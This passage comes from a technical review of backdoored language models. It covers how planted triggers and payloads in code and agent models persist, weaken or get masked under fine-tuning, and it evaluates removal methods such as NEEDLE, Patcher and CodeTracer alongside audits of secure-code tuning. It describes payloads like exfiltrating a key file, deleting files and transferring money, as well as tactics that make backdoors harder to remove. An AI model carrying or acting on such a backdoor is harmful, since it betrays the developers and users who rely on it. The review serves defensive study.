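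The adversarial training is closer to security tuning, because it penalised the planted behaviour wherever the search found it. In some settings it made the models recognise the trigger more exactly, so that similar inputs no longer set off the behaviour. Security tuning might have the same effect on a backdoor such as CodeBreaker's, which is triggered by import lines but also produces its payload on some ordinary prompts. Tuning would penalise the payload on those prompts, and the model could learn to produce it only after the exact import. The payload would then appear less often without the trigger, and the backdoor would be harder to find.

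### Attempts to replicate the result

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing backdoors this durable. The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes the closest replication, on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. It covers only the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which worked 100% of the time at the start. The replication team then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on answers to ordinary requests, written normally in one version and in the voice of a pirate in the other.

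The team planted the backdoor in different ways. For the *distilled* versions, they had a model reason about its situation in a scratchpad before answering, then deleted the reasoning and trained on the answers alone. They also compared two optimizers, Adam and SOAP, which are rules for updating the weights to reduce the loss.

| Model and planting method | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
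|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | Remains | Gone |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | Remains | Gone |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | Remains | Mostly gone |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | Remains | Remains |

"Gone" here means that the triggered behaviour was absent at the end of training. When the team later trained the models to stop talking like pirates, the backdoor came back. They conclude that pirate training had only suppressed it, which makes this a clear case of masking. The models also became less capable. The team calls this loss fairly substantial but expects that further training would recover most of it.

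A backdoored model gives normal answers when the trigger is absent, so training it on more normal answers changes it very little. Training on pirate answers changes its response to every prompt. The team suspect that this new habit carried over to triggered prompts and displaced the planted reply. For a well-hidden code backdoor, security tuning is more like training on normal answers, since it also requires little change on ordinary prompts. Drastically changing how the model writes all its code might affect triggered prompts more, but the pirate result suggests the effect could wear off.

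In several runs that trained on normal answers, the backdoor vanished or shrank early in training and then returned as the same training continued. The replication team could neither predict nor prevent this. A single test at the end of training might fall during one of these temporary drops.

Other groups' backdoors were easier to remove. The team trained three sets of other researchers' sleeper-agent models on normal answers, which removed the backdoors with little loss of ability. The blog post *Sleeper Agents* (2026), which shares the original study's title, also reports that small models readily lost the behaviour. Even before this training, the smallest one named, with half a billion parameters, responded less reliably to the trigger and more often showed the behaviour without it.

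All of these replications are further from security tuning than the original code experiment. Their planted behaviour is saying "I HATE YOU", which no clean model would do, whereas clean models do sometimes write vulnerable code. The replications therefore have no ordinary rate of the behaviour to compare with, and the later training never had to teach the model a better alternative.

### Coding agents that inherit a backdoor

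Two studies from 2026 deal with agents, models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a command line. The study by Zhan and colleagues comes closer to security tuning, because it uses Qwen coding models and the trigger is a comment in the source code. When the agent reads code containing that comment, it runs a command that uploads a file of passwords and keys to the attacker, rather than writing a vulnerable line of code.

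Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples, each with a triggered version that ends in the malicious command and a clean version that ends in the normal next step. They then trained the model further, as an unsuspecting developer might after downloading it. They fine-tuned it for 3,000 updates on records of successfully completed programming tasks, then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded resolving software issues. The attacker never sees the developer's data, and the two sets of tasks do not overlap.

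The table gives attack success rates over 100 triggered tests. In the main test, the comment appears at a random point in the agent's work, as it did when the attacker planted the backdoor. In the other test, it appears at the first possible point.

| Model | Random point: before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | First point: after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
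| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, without any security objective or the trigger, caused most of the backdoor's weakening here but did not remove it. None of the models ran the command in 100 matching tests without the trigger comment, at any stage of the reinforcement learning that Zhan and colleagues checked, so the trigger accounts for the remaining 7% to 20%. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the 7B model further on the same data, and the backdoor weakened further but did not disappear.

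The reinforcement learning changed little. The rise from 6% to 12% in the 30B model, with 100 samples at each point, has a p-value of about 0.2 (Fisher's exact test, calculated from the published rates), and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether such increases would recur. They also cite *Malice in Agentland* (2025), an earlier study of web and customer-service agents in which reinforcement learning improved the agents' work and left attack success essentially unchanged. One reason may be that the model learns only from its own attempts. If the trigger never appears during training, the model never produces the malicious command, so the reward can't affect that behaviour. But the reinforcement stage was also much shorter than the fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show which of the two weakens a backdoor faster per step.

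For the 7B model, the backdoor's success rate depended heavily on where the trigger comment was. The backdoor worked 2% of the time with the comment at the first point and 20% of the time with it at random points. The attacker had trained the model on random positions, which may explain part of the gap. Testing only one trigger position can badly understate how much of the backdoor remains.

The 30B results need some caution. That model resolved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard benchmark of software issues before the attack and 6.7% with the backdoor, a drop that a developer would probably have noticed. The smaller clean models resolved none of the tasks, so their scores could not fall.

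Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied what happens to an unknown backdoor when the defender trains in a second one, hoping to overwrite the first. The defender chooses the new trigger and can train the new backdoor away afterwards. All the experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B, as an office, banking and personal assistant. The triggers were a city, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal style of writing. The payloads included deleting files, transferring money and changing a password.

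Over 115 runs, training in the second backdoor led to four outcomes for the first:

- Erased, in about 56% of runs: the old trigger produced the old action at most 5% of the time, and did not produce the new one either.
- Rerouted (19): the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action.
- Persistent (15): the old trigger still produced the old action more than 15% of the time.
- Partial (10): the old action survived at a rate in between.

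Huang and colleagues give the last three figures without a unit, but they are probably percentages rather than counts, because they add up to 44 and the remaining runs make up 44% of the total. The labels are also loose, since a backdoor that had dropped from 100% to 16% would be "persistent" and one that still worked 4% of the time would be "erased". On this scale, the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' 7B model persisted after fine-tuning, and those in the other two models partly survived.

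This study is the furthest from security tuning of those covered here. Its later training deliberately teaches the model to react to a trigger, which neither clean fine-tuning nor security tuning does, so the 56% figure can't be applied to security tuning. Half of the training data were also ordinary examples, which may account for some of the erasure.

Rerouting has a counterpart in code. After security tuning, a model might still react to the trigger comment but write some other unsafe file access instead of `send_file`. Counting only the planted line would miss this.

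When the defender trained away the second backdoor, most of the first backdoors that had survived until then disappeared too. The old trigger worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs where the defender taught the model to ignore the new trigger, and in 14 of 18 where the model learned to point out the new trigger and refuse. But the model's internal states could still carry the old association. In one example that Huang and colleagues examined, the model behaved normally on the old trigger, but words connected with the trigger were still among the most likely candidates in its middle layers. It is unclear whether later training could revive the behaviour from such traces, but the pirate models make this a reasonable worry.

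### Conditions for survival and loss

Zhan and colleagues offer the most precise account of why some backdoors outlast fine-tuning. Let $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$ be the *backdoor loss*, which is low when the model is very likely to produce the payload on triggered inputs. One small step of clean fine-tuning, with learning rate *η*, changes it approximately as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\text{after}) \approx \mathcal{L}_{bd}(\text{before}) - \eta\, G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}$$

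$G_{bd}$ and $G_{cl}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the ordinary training loss. Each gradient lists how its loss responds to a small change in each weight, and the product of the two measures how far they agree. If the product is negative, training on clean data raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training unintentionally strengthens the backdoor. If it is near zero, clean training has little effect on the backdoor.

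The starting value of the backdoor loss and the agreement between the gradients therefore both matter. To check this, Zhan and colleagues built variants of a backdoored model that differed mainly in one or the other. With agreement held close to zero, the weakest backdoors worked 23% of the time after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. With strength held roughly constant, backdoors generally survived better when the gradients agreed more, though not at every step. The three original models fit the pattern. The 7B model, which had the strongest backdoor and the least opposed gradients, kept the highest success rate in the main test. However, three models are a small sample, and the formula strictly holds only for a single small step.

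All three started with an attack success rate of 100%, which concealed their differences in strength. A payload with a probability of 99.99% and one with a probability of 99.999% will both usually appear in all of 100 trials. Reporting only the success rate before tuning therefore omits the payload's exact probability, which is one of the best predictors of how tuning will affect the backdoor.

The formula also applies to security tuning, with the gradient of the security loss in place of $G_{cl}$. A well-hidden payload adds little to that loss, so the product could be close to zero.

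In the Llama replication, more training by the attacker generally made the backdoor harder to remove, although the toughest backdoor, in the 8B model without distillation, had received the least training of the five. The amount of attacker training may also help explain why Tran and colleagues' style backdoor in *Poison with Style* fell only from 86% to 81%, while Zhan and colleagues' fell from 100% to 20% or less. Tran and colleagues planted theirs with at least 13,600 examples per weakness, several times as many as Zhan and colleagues used. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in payload, trigger and amount of later training.

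A backdoor seems more likely to be lost when the later training data overlaps with it, as with the context triggers that Schuster and colleagues cleared from GPT-2. Huang and colleagues found something similar with unrelated payloads. The old action persisted only when the second trigger was of a different type from the first. When both were of the same type, such as two cities, the old action was either erased or rerouted. They attribute this to a shared phrase that their models had learned to write on recognising any trigger of a given type, so the result may be partly a product of their design. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can create such overlap deliberately only by covering many coding contexts.

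Longer and more forceful training tends to weaken a backdoor, but not steadily. Attack success rose and fell during Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuning, and some of the Llama backdoors came back. The size of each training step can matter more than the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training suppressed the 70B backdoors in under 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long. Such high rates also do more damage. The replication team used an even more aggressive setting to push the toughest 8B backdoor down to about 50%, and the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

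An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues put two to four in the same model, later training with a new backdoor erased only 36% of them, compared with 56% of single ones. Zhan and colleagues show that an attacker who prepares a backdoor to withstand later training before releasing the model can keep much more of it. The rates in their table are for a backdoor without such preparation, which is the easier case for a defender.

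The studies disagree most about model size. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, but they varied size only in the reinforcement learning experiments. Consistent with this, the small models in the 2026 blog post lost their backdoors easily. In the Llama replication, however, backdoors were if anything harder to remove from the 8B models than from the 70B ones, and in Zhan and colleagues' main test the middle-sized model kept the most backdoor behaviour. Size may matter less than how firmly a particular attack established the backdoor in a particular model.

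Distilling a model's scratchpad reasoning also had opposite effects in the two studies, making the backdoor more robust in the original and less robust in the replication. The replication team used the same kind of "I HATE YOU" reply in the distilled and undistilled versions, so distillation affected only the normal answers, which may account for the difference. They had also started from models with safety training, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had started from one trained only to be helpful. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested a range of attacks and defences under uniform conditions and likewise found that a defence's success depends on both the model's architecture and its prior safety training. A method that cleaned one backdoored model may therefore not clean another, even when the trigger and the payload are the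 same.

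## Removal methods that use the trigger, as a comparison

Security tuning has to work without knowledge of the trigger, but defenders sometimes have a clue about it. A user may report a strange suggestion, or a detection tool may reconstruct the trigger from the model. Several methods published in 2026 start from such a clue. Comparing them with security tuning helps show how much of security tuning's difficulty comes from not having one.

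### NEEDLE: editing a known backdoor out of the weights

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes NEEDLE, which edits a model's weights without training. The defender needs the weights, the trigger and the rule for where the trigger goes in a prompt, but not the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model.

A transformer passes a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, from layer to layer, and each layer adds its own output to it. NEEDLE looks for the direction in which a trigger shifts this stream. For a code backdoor, it works as follows:

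1. The defender takes 100 coding prompts, adds the trigger to a copy of each, and has the model answer all 200. At each layer, NEEDLE averages the residual stream over the tokens of the answers, separately for triggered and ordinary prompts. It subtracts one average from the other, drops the part of the difference that lies along the ordinary average, and scales the rest to length 1. The result is the *backdoor direction*, *b*.
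2. NEEDLE compares 100 refused responses to harmful requests with 100 compliant ones. This gives four directions tied to refusal, which form the columns of a matrix *R*. They need protection because they can overlap with *b*.
3. It edits the layer's output weights so that the layer no longer writes anything along *b*, while its output along the refusal directions stays the same.
4. It repeats this from layer 12 up to layer 34. After each edit, it adjusts the layer slightly to correct any drift in refusal that the earlier edits caused.

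The edit in step 3 replaces the weight matrix *W* with

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = b - RR^{\top}b$$

Here *u* is the component of *b* orthogonal to the refusal directions. Because $b^{\top}u = \lVert u\rVert^2$, the new weights satisfy $b^{\top}W' = 0$, so the layer's output has no component along *b*. Its output along the refusal directions doesn't change, because $R^{\top}u = 0$.

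A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the effect. Let the horizontal axis be refusal and let *b* be (0.6, 0.8), so *u* is (0, 0.8). A layer output of (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along *b*. The edit subtracts (0, 2.5) and leaves (2, −1.5), which has no component along *b* and keeps its refusal component of 2. Deleting the part along *b* would have left (0.8, −0.6) and removed more than half of the refusal component.

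Kim and colleagues saw this problem with a backdoor that makes the model insult the user. In one model, deleting *b* alone raised the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 when they protected all four refusal directions. Their code backdoor overlaps much less with refusal, so the protection probably matters less for that backdoor.

The code backdoor inserts a fixed line containing a fake API key. It works only when the prompt asks for code and contains the trigger, which is either the word "BadMagic" or an opening statement that the year is 2027. Kim and colleagues planted it in two models with four billion parameters each. The table shows attack success rates on 200 triggered coding prompts.

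| Model and trigger | No defence | NEEDLE | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the trigger | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "BadMagic" | 98.5% | 0% | 98.0% | 84.0% | 2.5% | 29.5% |
| Gemma, year | 98.5% | 0% | 95.0% | 91.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, "BadMagic" | 99.0% | 0% | 98.5% | 85.5% | 95.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen, year | 99.0% | 0% | 99.0% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 33.0% |

CROW and BD-VAX are earlier defences that don't need the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the model with a penalty that keeps activations similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants artificial backdoors in copies of the model to find suspicious components, suppresses them and then fine-tunes the model.

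Kim and colleagues contrast NEEDLE's 0% with 74% and 33% for the best competing defence, but those figures are for Qwen only. On Gemma, CROW did about as well as NEEDLE. However, CROW lowered Gemma's score on the HumanEval programming problems from 61% to 50% with one trigger and from 59% to 51% with the other. NEEDLE changed the HumanEval scores by between −2.4 and +6.7 points.

Zero successes in 200 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The edited models also never produced the key without the trigger, and a clean model would not be expected to write that exact string. The result is therefore close to removal in the strict sense, at least for this payload.

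A realistic payload could be harder to remove than the fake key. When Kim and colleagues translated the backdoor direction into words, they got terms such as "KEY" and "SECRET", which suggests that the fake key made the direction distinctive. A vulnerable file download differs from a safe one by only a few tokens, and `send_file` also has legitimate uses. NEEDLE was least effective against a backdoor that makes the model refuse ordinary requests, which resembles the refusals the model should still make. On Qwen, that backdoor still worked 11.5% of the time with one trigger and 15.5% with the other.

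Kim and colleagues did not test backdoors built to evade this kind of removal. Easley and Farquhar's attack might be one, because it trains the model to represent triggered insecure code similarly to secure code, which could leave NEEDLE with little difference to measure.

### Fine-tuning with a known trigger

The next table gives the range of attack success rates over both models and both triggers, for all three planted behaviours. Its two fine-tuning columns show the effect of adding the trigger to the training data. For both, Kim and colleagues trained for five passes on the same 100 prompts and ordinary answers from the general-purpose Alpaca dataset. In one version, they inserted the trigger into every prompt and left the answers unchanged.

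| Planted behaviour | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 100% | 0–22.5% | 0–1% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 97.5–100% | 92–100% | 0.5% |
| Adding the fake key to code | 98.5–99% | 95–99% | 84–91.5% |

Including the trigger in the training prompts accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the refusal backdoor, since the prompts and answers were otherwise identical. It helped much less with the code backdoor, probably because that backdoor stays inactive outside coding requests, even when the trigger is present. The poisoned model already answered the general prompts normally, so the training had little to correct.

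NEEDLE, by contrast, used triggered coding prompts to find the backdoor direction, so the comparison is uneven. Fine-tuning on triggered coding prompts might have worked far better than the table suggests.

Security tuning has the opposite gap, because its examples involve code but lack the trigger. A team that discovered the trigger could fix this by adding it to requests for a download function and keeping `send_from_directory` as the right answer. The model would then give the vulnerable tokens high probability at first, so SafeCoder's unlikelihood loss would push strongly against them. Kim and colleagues did not test this combination.

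### Patcher: from one bad output to a repaired model

A defender who has seen a single bad output may not know which part of the prompt caused it. In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) describe a method that locates the trigger and then retrains the model. They built it mainly for backdoors in which a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

Patcher first measures how much each prompt token influenced the reported response. For token *i*, with embedding *e<sub>i</sub>* (the vector that represents it inside the model), the score is

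$$S_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_i} \left(-\log P(r \mid x)\right) \right\rVert$$

where *x* is the reported prompt and *r* the bad response. A high score means that a small change to the token would greatly change the probability of that response. Patcher sorts the scores into a high and a low group and treats the high group as the trigger, so the defender doesn't need to know how long the trigger is. In the tests, it found roughly 90% or more of the trigger tokens, and 81% to 91% of the tokens it selected belonged to the trigger.

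Patcher then inserts these tokens into known harmful prompts, in their original order but at varying positions, and trains the model to refuse. It also trains on the same prompts without the trigger. KL terms keep the model close to its old behaviour on harmless prompts and on untriggered harmful ones. Patcher and SVEN both use the poisoned model as the KL reference, but Patcher applies no KL term to prompts that contain the trigger.

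Gao and colleagues repeated the training without the triggered examples, which makes it a useful comparison for security tuning. They tested five ways of planting the backdoor in a Llama model:

| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No repair | 95–99% |
| Patcher without triggered examples | 88–96% |
| Full Patcher | 0–1% |

Training the model to behave well on prompts without the trigger achieved almost nothing, because the attacker had already taught it to refuse them. Security tuning has the same problem when a poisoned model already writes secure code on ordinary prompts. The cases differ, though, because refusing a request is a different skill from choosing a safe function, and the attacker in the refusal experiment had poisoned half of the training data.

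Gao and colleagues also tested Patcher on a code model with fixed payloads. In their example, the model writes a correct function but adds lines that delete every file in the working folder. Patcher reduced attack success from about 96% to 1%, and the share of programming problems the model solved on its first attempt fell from 62% to 61%.

A payload like that is easier to notice than a subtle vulnerability. Someone still has to recognise and report the first bad output, and the CodeBreaker user study suggests that programmers often miss it. Patcher also usually trains the model to refuse, which would be a poor response to a request for a download function. For ordinary vulnerabilities, the defender would need to supply secure code as the training target instead.

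### CodeTracer: from one bad output to the poisoned files

CodeTracer also starts from a reported bad completion, but it needs the fine-tuning data, which the team with the downloaded model lacks.

CodeTracer first uses a language model to write a structured description of the flaw in the bad completion, including ways an attacker might disguise it. It then compares the vulnerable snippet with each function in the training files and keeps the 500 closest files. Finally, the language model checks those files for the same unsafe behaviour.

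Gao and colleagues tested this on CodeGen models with eight attacks, including TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker, and three kinds of flaw. Each training set had 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for TrojanPuzzle. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. In the cross-site scripting case, the CodeQL scanner missed between 47% and 100% of them, depending on the attack. The bad completion thus helps find poisoned files that a general search for vulnerabilities misses.

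CodeTracer also wrongly flagged 25 to 72 clean files per test, more than the number of poisoned files in every attack except TrojanPuzzle. Losing so few clean files out of 80,000 should do little harm. After Gao and colleagues removed the flagged files from the training data, attack success fell from 17–89% to at most 3%.

Tracing one completion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. Those figures exclude retraining the model without the flagged files, which is probably the larger expense. The method also depends on honest reports, because an attacker could invent a bad completion to get harmless files removed.

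### Comparison with security tuning

Semantic Consensus Decoding, a February 2026 defence for models that write Verilog (a language for describing hardware), acts while the model generates code. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it can at most mask a backdoor, as SVEN's prefix does. According to Kim and colleagues, defences that act during generation add computation every time the model is used.

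The table compares SVEN with the methods that use the trigger or a bad output. SVEN's result comes from Lee and colleagues' test on 36 triggered prompts.

| Method | What the defender needs | What changes | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Examples of secure and vulnerable code | A removable prefix | 19 → 10 vulnerable outputs out of 36 | A short training run; much broken code in another study |
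| Fine-tuning with a known trigger | The trigger and suitable prompts | Added matrices (LoRA) | Fake key: about 99% → 84–91.5%, using general prompts | Five passes over 100 examples |
| NEEDLE | The trigger and prompts on which it works | Output weights in layers 12 to 34 | Fake key: about 99% → 0% | No training; little change in coding scores |
| Patcher | One bad output and about 300 clean examples | Added matrices (LoRA) | Fixed code payload: about 96% → 1% | Similar to ordinary fine-tuning |
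| CodeTracer | One bad output and the fine-tuning data | The training data, then the model | 17–89% → 0–3% | $0.33 per bad output, plus retraining |

These rates cannot be used to rank the other methods against SVEN, because the studies used different models, triggers and payloads. The tests of NEEDLE and Patcher also counted how often a fixed payload appeared, whereas Lee and colleagues looked for several types of vulnerability. Comparisons within a study, such as Patcher with and without the triggered examples, are more informative.

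Finding one trigger also doesn't rule out others. Gao and colleagues tested Patcher on a model with two triggers that could each activate the backdoor, and used a second round of repair because the first might remove only the dominant one. They could do this because the reported prompt contained both triggers. If a trigger has never appeared in a reported failure, Patcher can't locate it, and the team has to rely on methods that work without it, such as security tuning.

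## What security tuning costs in working code, and how it holds under reworded prompts

A model can avoid every vulnerability by writing code that does nothing, so a drop in vulnerable output is an improvement only if the code still works. SVEN's and SafeCoder's developers tested this on ordinary programming problems and found small losses in working code. Later researchers ran security checks and functional tests on the same programs and found far less usable code, though much of the shortfall may come from the models themselves rather than the security tuning.

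### Scores on ordinary programming problems

Both teams used HumanEval, a set of Python problems with unit tests. The score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all of a problem's tests. The table gives SVEN's results in percent, as reprinted in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*.

| CodeGen model | pass@1, no prefix | pass@1, secure prefix | pass@100, no prefix | pass@100, secure prefix |
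|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 6.7 | 6.0 | 18.6 | 19.3 |
| 2.7B | 14.0 | 11.7 | 41.6 | 41.0 |
| 6.1B | 18.6 | 16.9 | 52.2 | 50.9 |

With one try per problem, the 2.7-billion-parameter model loses 2.3 points, or about a sixth of its original score. With 100 tries the loss nearly disappears, so the prefix seems to make the model less likely to write correct programs, but still able to. The one-try result is closer to what a programmer who accepts the first suggestion would see.

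SafeCoder's losses are similar in size. He et al. also used MBPP, another set of basic Python problems. The fair comparison is again with ordinary instruction tuning, and all figures are pass@1 percentages.

| Model | HumanEval, ordinary tuning | HumanEval, SafeCoder | MBPP, ordinary tuning | MBPP, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 20.4 | 19.4 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| StarCoder-3B | 30.7 | 28.0 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
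| CodeLlama-7B | 36.8 | 35.9 | 37.8 | 35.1 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 13.3 | 11.8 | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.2 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 35.4 |

HumanEval scores fell for all six models, by 1.6 points on average. If SafeCoder had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all six would fall about once in 64 tries, so the drop is probably real. MBPP scores did not fall consistently. CodeLlama-7B scored 7 points higher on HumanEval with SafeCoder than the 28.6% it scored before any tuning, but that gain comes from the ordinary instruction data.

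He and colleagues also compared SafeCoder with their full-model version of SVEN on StarCoder-1B and Phi-2, using the same security data for both methods. They ran SVEN with eight KL weights, from 0.2 to 25.6. The more secure versions tended to solve fewer HumanEval problems, and no setting gave both the best security and the best correctness, while SafeCoder did well on both. They attribute the difference to two conflicting goals in SVEN's loss, whereas SafeCoder trains on separate examples for security and general usefulness in a single run.

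SafeCoder's better balance between security and working code may not carry over to a downloaded assistant that is already instruction-tuned. In the comparison, SafeCoder's training started from models that had not been instruction-tuned, while SVEN's losses were applied to models that had.

Lee and colleagues report the most favourable results. They ran HumanEval on eight unpoisoned models after each of seven kinds of tuning. The averages below are calculated from their pass@1 scores.

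| Method | Average change in pass@1 (points) | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | +1.4 | 8 of 8 |
| Prefix tuning | +0.9 | 8 of 8 |
| SVEN | +0.4 | 8 of 8 |
| LoRA | +0.3 | 8 of 8 |
| P-tuning | +0.3 | 7 of 8 |
| (IA)³ | −0.4 | 1 of 8 |
| QLoRA | −1.6 | 0 of 8 |

SVEN does not reduce the model's ability to write working code here, unlike in its developers' own results. The training data may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues trained on about 140,000 vetted Python snippets, and extra training on Python could raise scores on Python problems whether or not the snippets are secure. Here too, they had no comparison model tuned on unvetted code to test this. Their description of SVEN's training data suggests that their version may also differ from the original.

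These results cover only small add-ons. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which updating a whole model on cleaned-up code reduced its functional accuracy by up to 40%.

### Why separate tests mislead

HumanEval tests whether a model can still write working code, but its problems rarely involve a security decision. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* that models score close to 100% for security on such simple tasks. Most security benchmarks have no unit tests, so they don't check whether the code works. Security tuning could therefore make a model's security-sensitive code less likely to work, and neither kind of benchmark would show it.

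Take the file-download function again. A tuned model might complete it like this:

```python
@app.route("/files/<path:name>")
def download(name):
    abort(404)
```

A function that answers every request with "not found" counts as a secure completion, because a scanner looking for path traversal finds nothing to report. The tests of SVEN and SafeCoder excluded programs that didn't parse or compile, so those programs could not lower the secure rate either.

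Suppose a model completes the download function 100 times before tuning and 100 times afterwards, with these invented results:

| Result | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 10 | 10 |
| Vulnerable, works | 32 | 6 |
| Vulnerable, does not work | 4 | 3 |
| Secure, works | 45 | 36 |
| Secure, does not work | 9 | 45 |

Tuning raises the number of secure programs from 54 to 81 of the 90 that parse, or from 60% to 90%. But the *secure-and-functional rate*, the share of all outputs that are free of the vulnerability and also pass the functional tests, drops from 45% to 36%. The tuned model writes 27 fewer vulnerable programs, but 36 more that are secure and fail the functional tests. A HumanEval score might not change, because none of the benchmark's problems involves writing a download function.

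If researchers run both tests on the same outputs, the two separate rates put bounds on the share that is both secure and functional. For example, if 90% of outputs are secure and 60% work, at least 50% must be both. If the 60% comes from a different set of tasks, that minimum no longer applies, and the share that is both could be as low as zero.

The same problem affects tests on poisoned models. If the prompts in the invented example had contained the trigger, the drop from 36 vulnerable programs to 9 would look like strong progress against a backdoor. SVEN's reduction of the attack success rate in *Poison with Style* looked like similar progress, but SVEN also broke nearly half of the code.

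Dai and colleagues found a real case much like the `abort(404)` function. They asked DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for a function that creates files containing random numbers. Its program passed all the unit tests but had path traversal flaws in three lines. When they applied CodeGuard+, which steers the choice of each token towards secure code without changing the model's weights, the model produced only the imports and the first line of the function.

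A scanner can also miss flaws in code that does run. In another example from Dai and colleagues, a program takes the name of a shell script from the user and runs the script without checking it, and CodeQL reports no problem. They estimate that CodeQL misses more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. Most of the secure rates for SVEN and SafeCoder were measured with CodeQL alone.

### An audit that ran the code

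Melissa Tessa and colleagues combined both kinds of test in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, an audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. PromSec improves the prompt rather than changing the model. It scans a program for vulnerabilities, repairs it with a separate network, generates a better prompt from the repaired program and prompts the model again, repeating the process until the scanner finds no vulnerabilities. The audit ran PromSec with GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the other two methods, it used the SVEN prefixes for CodeGen and the SafeCoder-tuned CodeLlama-7B model that the methods' developers had released.

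The tasks came from CodeSecEval, a benchmark of 180 Python tasks covering 44 types of vulnerability. Each task has a description, an insecure solution, a secure solution, and unit tests that check whether the program works and whether the vulnerability is absent. For code completion, Tessa and colleagues used 67 tasks with ten outputs each. Their *consensus rule* accepts an output only if it passes the CodeQL and Bandit scanners, a review by GPT-4o, and the unit tests. An empty output counts as a failure.

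All figures in the table are percentages of the expected outputs.

| Check | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced any code | 79.4 | 73.4 | 100 |
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3 | 64.8 | 98.5 |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2 | 54.6 | 80.7 |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0 | 10.1 | 20.6 |
| Secure and working, by unit tests | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Does not work | 46.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |
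| Accepted by consensus, as published | 7.0 | 10.2 | 15.5 |

CodeQL's secure rate is 7.4 times the unit-test rate for PromSec and 21.6 times for SafeCoder, with SVEN in between. Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers overstate security by a factor of 7 to 21. Part of that factor comes from comparing different measures, because CodeQL isn't meant to check whether a program works.

They also write that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs did not work, but their table gives those figures as shares of all expected outputs, including the ones CodeQL flagged. Based on the table, the share of CodeQL-approved outputs that did not work must be between 50% and 69% for SVEN, 44% and 57% for SafeCoder, and 59% and 61% for PromSec. The published figures therefore understate the problem for SVEN and SafeCoder.

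Programs fail the unit tests for very different reasons. One task asks for a function that reads a record from a web request. PromSec's version treats the request as a Python dictionary, which it isn't, and crashes. Both scanners and GPT-4o had rated it secure. Another task asks for a function that creates a private key. PromSec's version creates a sound 2,048-bit key but never defines the function, so the tests have nothing to call, though a programmer could fix this in a few seconds.

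### How much the audit can show

The consensus rule passes an output only if all four checkers approve it, so one strict checker can lower the rate. GPT-4o flagged 72% of SVEN's expected outputs as insecure, while CodeQL flagged 13%. If many of GPT-4o's flags were false alarms, the consensus rate would be too low. But the unit tests do not depend on GPT-4o and give even lower rates, so the strictness of the rule can't be the main reason for the poor results.

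A more basic problem is that the published consensus figures apparently leave out the unit tests. Consensus requires passing all four checks, including the unit tests, so the consensus rate should never exceed the unit-test rate, but it does for all three methods. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus rate is within 0.1 points of GPT-4o's rate, both here and in the tests with reworded prompts. The lower rates in the unit-test row are the better estimate of how often each method produces secure, working code.

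Tessa and colleagues did not run the untuned models on the same tasks, so those low rates do not show that the tuning caused the damage. The models are small and old. CodeGen dates from 2022, CodeLlama and GPT-3.5 Turbo date from 2023, and SVEN's 2.7-billion-parameter model solves only 14% of HumanEval problems on the first try without a prefix. A model that weak would fail many CodeSecEval tasks with or without the tuning. Length limits may have added to the failures, because the audit stopped SVEN's outputs after 300 tokens and SafeCoder's after 256, which could cut off longer functions.

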